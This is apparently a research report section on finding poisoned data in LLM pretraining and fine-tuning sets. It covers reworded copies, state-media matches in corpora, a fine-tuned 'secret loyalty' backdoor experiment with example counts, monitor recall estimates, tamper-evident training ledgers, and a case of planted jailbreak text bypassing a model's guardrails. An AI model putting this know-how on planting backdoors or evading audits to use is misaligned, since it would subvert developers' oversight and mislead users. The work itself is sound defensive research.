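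Repetition can still be effective when the copies are reworded. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten copies of each of 100 short sequences into a model's fine-tuning data, then tested whether the model's probabilities distinguished those sequences from new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when about four words in each copy were different, and 0.59 with a single copy. The model was therefore learning from all the near-copies together, including ones that an exact-match search would miss. These tests measured memorization, so the result may not fully apply to preferences.

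An embedding search can group reworded copies, but it can also group sincere opinions, since hundreds of people may independently write that Citroens are comfortable. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of coordinated accounts on the social network X, found that clustering methods without a strict distance limit mixed copies with other posts on the same topic. With a strict limit, it found 514,958 duplicate posts from 4,938 accounts.

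A strict limit will miss planted texts that an attacker has written afresh each time, which is easy with a language model. The searcher then has to rely on where and when the texts appeared, and perhaps on which side they favor. When people sincerely compare two car makers, each maker usually gets some support, so a burst of new comments that all favor the same one is suspicious. A good product launch could also cause such a burst, and nobody has published error rates for this kind of test on a pretraining corpus.

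### Copies with innocent explanations

Most near-copies on the web have nothing to do with poisoning. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model in the K2 family, found that small clusters were usually versions of one page revised over the years, such as a staff list. *CuraWeb* (2026) found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, partly because crawlers had collected the same page at different times. The same news agency stories, press releases and manufacturers' product descriptions also appear on many unrelated sites.

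The developer can remove the copies without knowing why they exist. Keeping one copy of each repeated passage would have reduced the 10,400 planted texts in the experiment to 40, though it would also have removed some harmless repetition.

Proof is much harder, because an advertising campaign aimed at car buyers could produce the same cluster. An investigator would also need evidence of who placed the texts and why, such as payment records or messages between the people involved.

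### Searches of real corpora

Researchers have searched real training data for material that favors governments. Waight and colleagues compared nearly 200 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus, with about 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found that 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with those articles. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions.

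The researchers used a low similarity threshold, and two reviewers checked pairs just above it by hand. One judged 85.6% of the pairs to be copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged 94.8%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a search by web address alone would have missed most of them. But many matches shared only standard official phrases, which can spread without anyone directing it. The researchers think the resulting influence on models has so far been mostly unintentional.

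Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media sites by web address and collected 118 million articles. The English part of the corpora alone holds more than 15 trillion tokens. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, so it can make up a large share of the data for a small language. The outlets had known state ties, and many were editorially independent, so the count doesn't measure covert planting.

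The closest case to a deliberate attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. Their presence in the crawl doesn't mean that a developer trained on them. DFRLab tested a large Meta model on text from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and couldn't get the model to reproduce any of it. The same model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.

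All three searches started from a list of known articles, websites or networks. No published search appears to have found covertly planted favoritism in a real pretraining corpus without starting from such a list. This is weak evidence about how common such poison is, because a search that starts from known sources can't find an attacker nobody suspects.

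## Favoritism planted in fine-tuning, and how the two stages compare

A fine-tuning set is small enough for the strongest available model to read in full, but any search covers only recorded data. Insiders are best placed to poison fine-tuning, and they may be able to train the model on examples that never enter the records.

### How much data a narrow loyalty took

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows how much fine-tuning data a conditional loyalty can require. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 chatbots, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models learned to encourage extreme and harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favored that politician. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

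The training set held 60,237 invented conversations. According to the LessWrong post of the same title, about 65% of them showed the loyalty, which comes to about 39,000. In the rest, the model refused because the user either was not extreme or supported a different politician. In new conversations where the user was extreme and supported the favored politician, each of the three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

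Lamerton and Roger used the same setup to plant a simple backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. After training on 896 examples, the model declared its love for the politician whenever a fixed phrase appeared. Planting the loyalty took 67 times as many examples and worked less reliably.

They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. A backdoor links one phrase to one sentence, while a loyal model has to judge the user's views, work out whom those views would help, and write varied answers that its earlier safety training taught it to refuse.

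The figure of 60,000 comes from one experiment and isn't a general minimum. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they penalized changes to the model's behavior in ordinary conversations. A milder loyalty, such as recommending one company's software, would not have to overcome refusals and might need fewer examples. Still, the result is consistent with the pretraining experiments, where favoritism and malicious commands also seemed to need more poison than gibberish did.

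Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poisoned conversations with real ones from WildChat. They kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000, counting repeats, and lowered the poison's share of the data from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%, at which point the model saw about 1.5 million examples. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, respectively, differences that are within the range of chance. Dilution also hardly mattered in the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues. But no run by Lamerton and Roger used fewer poisoned examples, so nobody knows how few would have been enough.

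If a loyalty does need this much data, someone can find it by reading random examples. In a set the size of Olmo 3's, with 2.15 million examples, 39,000 would make up 1.8%. Reading 165 random examples would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 39,000. For the 896-example backdoor, the same chance would require reading about 7,200.

Attackers also have reason to use more data than the minimum. After about 1,000 training examples, the simple backdoor produced its sentence in 21% of conversations that didn't contain the trigger, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. The rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples.

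The refusals similarly helped limit the loyalty to the intended politician. When the researchers left them out, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behavior in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. A well-hidden loyalty may therefore leave groups of similar conversations in the data in which the answer changes with the name. A searcher could group similar examples and compare the answers given for different names. At the pace of the newspaper study by Silcock and colleagues, computing vectors for two million examples would take a few hours on one GPU. The idea is untested, and it wouldn't catch an attacker who accepted a less selective loyalty.

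### What a cheap monitor caught

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could spot the poisoned conversations. They gave it 100 randomly chosen transcripts from each mixture and asked it only to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each one was as training data. They did not mention loyalty or politicians.

The researchers report only the monitor's precision on transcripts with the top rating, but the share of poisoned transcripts in each mixture gives an estimate of its recall. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% mixture should contain about 12.5 poisoned transcripts, so finding five implies a recall of about 40%.

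| Poison share | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Implied recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 48% | 2.1% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 32% | 2.1% |

These samples are tiny. Across the three mixtures, nine of about 22 poisoned transcripts were found, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. An appendix to the LessWrong post gives the sample size as 200 instead of 100. If that is correct, the recall and the false-alarm rate were both about half as high.

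A monitor with 41% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate makes poison about 20 times as common among the flagged examples as it was before, as long as the poison is rare. How useful that is depends on where the search starts:

| Where the monitor searches | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, 39,000 poisoned | 16,000 | 42,000 | 1 in 4 |
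| 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, 90 poisoned | 37 | 43,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reference corpus, 250 poisoned | 100 | 300 million | 1 in 3 million |

Reading 43,000 flagged examples at one minute each would take one person about 18 weeks, which is tedious but possible, unlike reading 300 million documents. The last row is only an illustration, since web pages differ from chatbot conversations. Both false alarms in the most diluted mixture were real WildChat conversations with explicit content, and the researchers expect better instructions to reduce such errors.

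Lamerton and Roger argue that a single fine-tuning example in which the assistant gives practical guidance for political violence should trigger a full investigation, because it has no innocent explanation. This argument holds for flagrant poison, but an example in which the assistant recommends one company's database over another's would look like normal training data, and a monitor rating how concerning it is would probably give it a 1.

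Reading the data worked better than questioning the models. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favored never uncovered the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would activate it. When auditors knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on the undiluted models and 3% on the diluted ones.

Some poisoned data contains nothing a reader could spot. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested covert preference data that names no entity. They found that its effect survived eleven data-level defenses and depended on the poison's share of the training set, not the number of poisoned examples. Against data like this, records of who produced each example are likely to be more useful than the text.

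### The two stages side by side

The table below compares the reference corpus with a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's. The reading costs for fine-tuning assume 45 billion tokens, the estimate for all of Olmo 3's training after the base model, so they are probably too high for the main set alone. The poison counts come from experiments with different models and behaviors, and are not forecasts of how many an attacker would use.

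| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 billion documents | 2.15 million examples |
| Poison for a simple backdoor | 250 (0.0000017%) | 90 to 900 (0.004% to 0.04%) |
| Poison for favoritism or loyalty | about 10,400 (0.00007%) | about 39,000 (1.8%) |
| Random draws for a 95% chance of one backdoor example | 180 million | 7,200 to 72,000 |
| Random draws for a 95% chance of one favoritism or loyalty example | 4.3 million | 165 |
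| Full read with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $750,000 | $2,250 |
| Full read with Claude Fable 5.2 | $60 million | $180,000 |
| Gradients for attribution, with a 7-billion-parameter model | 464,000 GPU-hours | about 70 GPU-hours |
| Who could have planted it | Anyone who can publish on crawled pages, and insiders | Mostly insiders, and some users |
| Survival to deployment | Favoritism mostly fades; 250 documents unproven | Probably better, but little tested |
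| Complete records | Published for open models; web text also has an outside archive | Published for open models; usually no outside archive |

Reading the fine-tuning data with the most expensive model costs about a quarter as much as reading the pretraining corpus with the cheapest one. Attribution is also far more practical, taking an estimated 70 GPU-hours at the pace of Li and colleagues. The searcher can also skip LoRIF's second compression step, since the more detailed gradients for 2.15 million examples would take up less than 2 terabytes.

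A developer who plans ahead can avoid most of the extra computation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing a fine-tuned model for attribution usually takes one or two more passes over the training set, and often takes more computation than the fine-tuning did. Training already calculates a gradient for each example and then discards it. The Traceprop software saves that information during training, along with the name of the file each example came from. Liu and colleagues also ran their attribution software on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without changing the program that trained it.

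The two stages are open to different attackers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders can poison web text without breaking into anything, but can't control whether it survives filtering or influences the model as intended. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

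Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. An insider may also be able to study the developer's filters and choose data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne note that users without such access can still influence training through feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Outsiders could also insert poisoned data through collections of real conversations such as WildChat.

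Favoritism planted in fine-tuning has a better chance of lasting than favoritism planted in pretraining, because less clean training follows it. But fine-tuning is often not the last stage, and Souly and colleagues found that enough clean examples afterwards can almost eliminate a fine-tuned backdoor. Lamerton and Roger tested their models without any further training.

The diluted models' loyalties also appeared less often in unfamiliar conversations. An automated auditor called Petri, which was told the politician and the activating conditions, held 20 conversations with each model. The three undiluted models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of them. The three diluted models, whose data looked most like a real fine-tuning set, showed it in three of their 60 conversations combined. Even the higher figures are hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of its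 conversations before it was trained to be loyal.

### A search covers only recorded data

If an employee adds 900 examples to a training run but not to the stored copy of its data, even a search with perfect recall on that copy will find none of them. Tom Davidson's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) therefore treats tamper-proof records of all training data as a condition for a strong defense.

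Davidson describes three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model with a different one, audits the trained model, and tracks everything it was trained on in a way that nobody can secretly alter. Plan B leaves out the tracking, and Plan C also leaves out the protection against replacement. Davidson suspects that frontier AI companies are at Plan C. If so, it would be easier for an attacker to fine-tune a separate copy of the model and deploy it than to poison the official training data, and a search of that data would find nothing.

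The note presents Plan B as a temporary measure at most. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could cause a catastrophe, partly because AI will have made the engineering easier. But if very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies are more likely to be at Plan B.

At least one leading developer is still building such records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* listed "comprehensive, centralized records" of all critical AI development activities as a goal for January 1, 2027. One purpose is to make sure that insiders, outside attackers or AI models haven't manipulated training.

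*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that makes later changes to a training record visible:

1. Before training, the developer combines the identifiers of all the documents into a single hash, and records another hash for the model's starting parameters.
2. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents the model has just trained on, its test results and a hash of its new parameters.
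3. Each entry's hash also depends on all the entries before it, so changing one entry invalidates every later hash.

An insider who controls the whole ledger could change an entry and recalculate everything after it. To prevent this, someone the insider doesn't control must keep a copy of the latest hash. The identifiers must also depend on the documents' content, or an insider could replace a document and keep its identifier.

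A ledger of this kind shows that nobody has changed the record since it was made. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that the ledger doesn't verify that the training happened as recorded. An insider could log a clean batch of documents while training the model on a different one.

A signed record has the same limit, but it can help detect replaced models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a record that lists the dataset versions and hashes, sampling rules, code, software environment, training settings and hardware. The developer signs the record and ties it to a hash of the finished model, so a customer can check that it belongs to the exact file they received. The signature identifies who vouches for the record, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe them.

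Detecting hidden data requires evidence about what the model did not train on, but most methods for checking training data can only show that a model did use a given document. *Training Witnesses* (2026) introduces a method meant to also show that a model did not use a document. It saves a small fingerprint of the model's state at every update, and a verifier checks a random sample of the updates instead of repeating the whole run.

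A verifier could expose hidden poison by checking a random sample of training updates. With 128 examples per update, a set of 2.15 million takes about 16,800 updates. If an insider replaced one example in each of 90 updates, a random check of 560 updates, or about 3% of the run, would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered update. This assumes that replacing a single example changes the fingerprint noticeably. Such a small change may be hard to detect because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The developer also has to save the fingerprints during training, so the method can't clear a model that already exists.

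In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the text itself while it trains, so no complete dataset exists beforehand to search. Davidson suggests treating data generated partway through training with extra caution, and using it only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

### Where to search first

The best argument for starting with fine-tuning data is that it is cheaper to check. A developer can use a strong model to review all of it, and a person would probably notice a loyalty planted in a large share of the examples within the first few hundred. Fine-tuning data may also need more scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than web text, because companies expect outsiders to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

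The little public evidence from developers is reassuring but limited. Anthropic used an oversight process to check whether a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards agreed with the principles it wants its models to follow. This found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later check of another sample also flagged nothing. Such a check could miss a small backdoor even if it recognized every poisoned example. If 39,000 of 2.15 million examples had been used to plant a loyalty, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 180 of them. If only 90 had been used to plant a backdoor, the sample would contain none of them about two-thirds of the time.

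Insiders are also the attackers most able to keep poison out of the recorded data, so finding no poison there is weaker evidence that fine-tuning was clean than it might seem, even though the search is easy to run.

Pretraining has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Many more people can attempt to poison it, and searching it is expensive and produces far more false alarms. But outsiders' poison can reach the model only through the data the developer collects, so it should be in the stored corpus. Common Crawl also keeps its own copy of much of the web text, so if an insider adds documents to the corpus under false web addresses, the developer can check them against that copy. A private fine-tuning set usually has no independent copy. Developers also often train several models on much the same corpus, so one search can protect all of them.

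A developer with no particular suspect should check the fine-tuning data first. Reading all of it would take little from the budget for searching the pretraining corpus. After that, keeping better records would probably add more protection than rereading the data, since rereading can't reveal examples that nobody logged.

An allegation can change the order of the search. If it concerns a foreign influence campaign, the searcher should start with web pages where the public can post and with sites linked to the campaign. If it concerns an employee, the searcher should check whether the records account for every training step and whether the deployed model is the one the company trained before reading the data.

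### Poison split across both stages

An attacker who can reach both stages might split the poison between them so that a reviewer who saw only one part would have little reason to flag it. For example, web documents could associate a company with some neutral idea, and fine-tuning examples could teach the model to favor that idea.

The auditing game run by Marks and colleagues had a similar split, since some of the model's habits came from invented documents and never appeared in its fine-tuning data.

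Searchers can look for such links by searching the data from one stage for what they found in the other. If a name, phrase or idea is unusually common in the fine-tuning examples, they can look it up in an index of the pretraining corpus in seconds. One team needs access to both datasets, and the method works only if the planted material in the two stages shares something the searcher can recognize.
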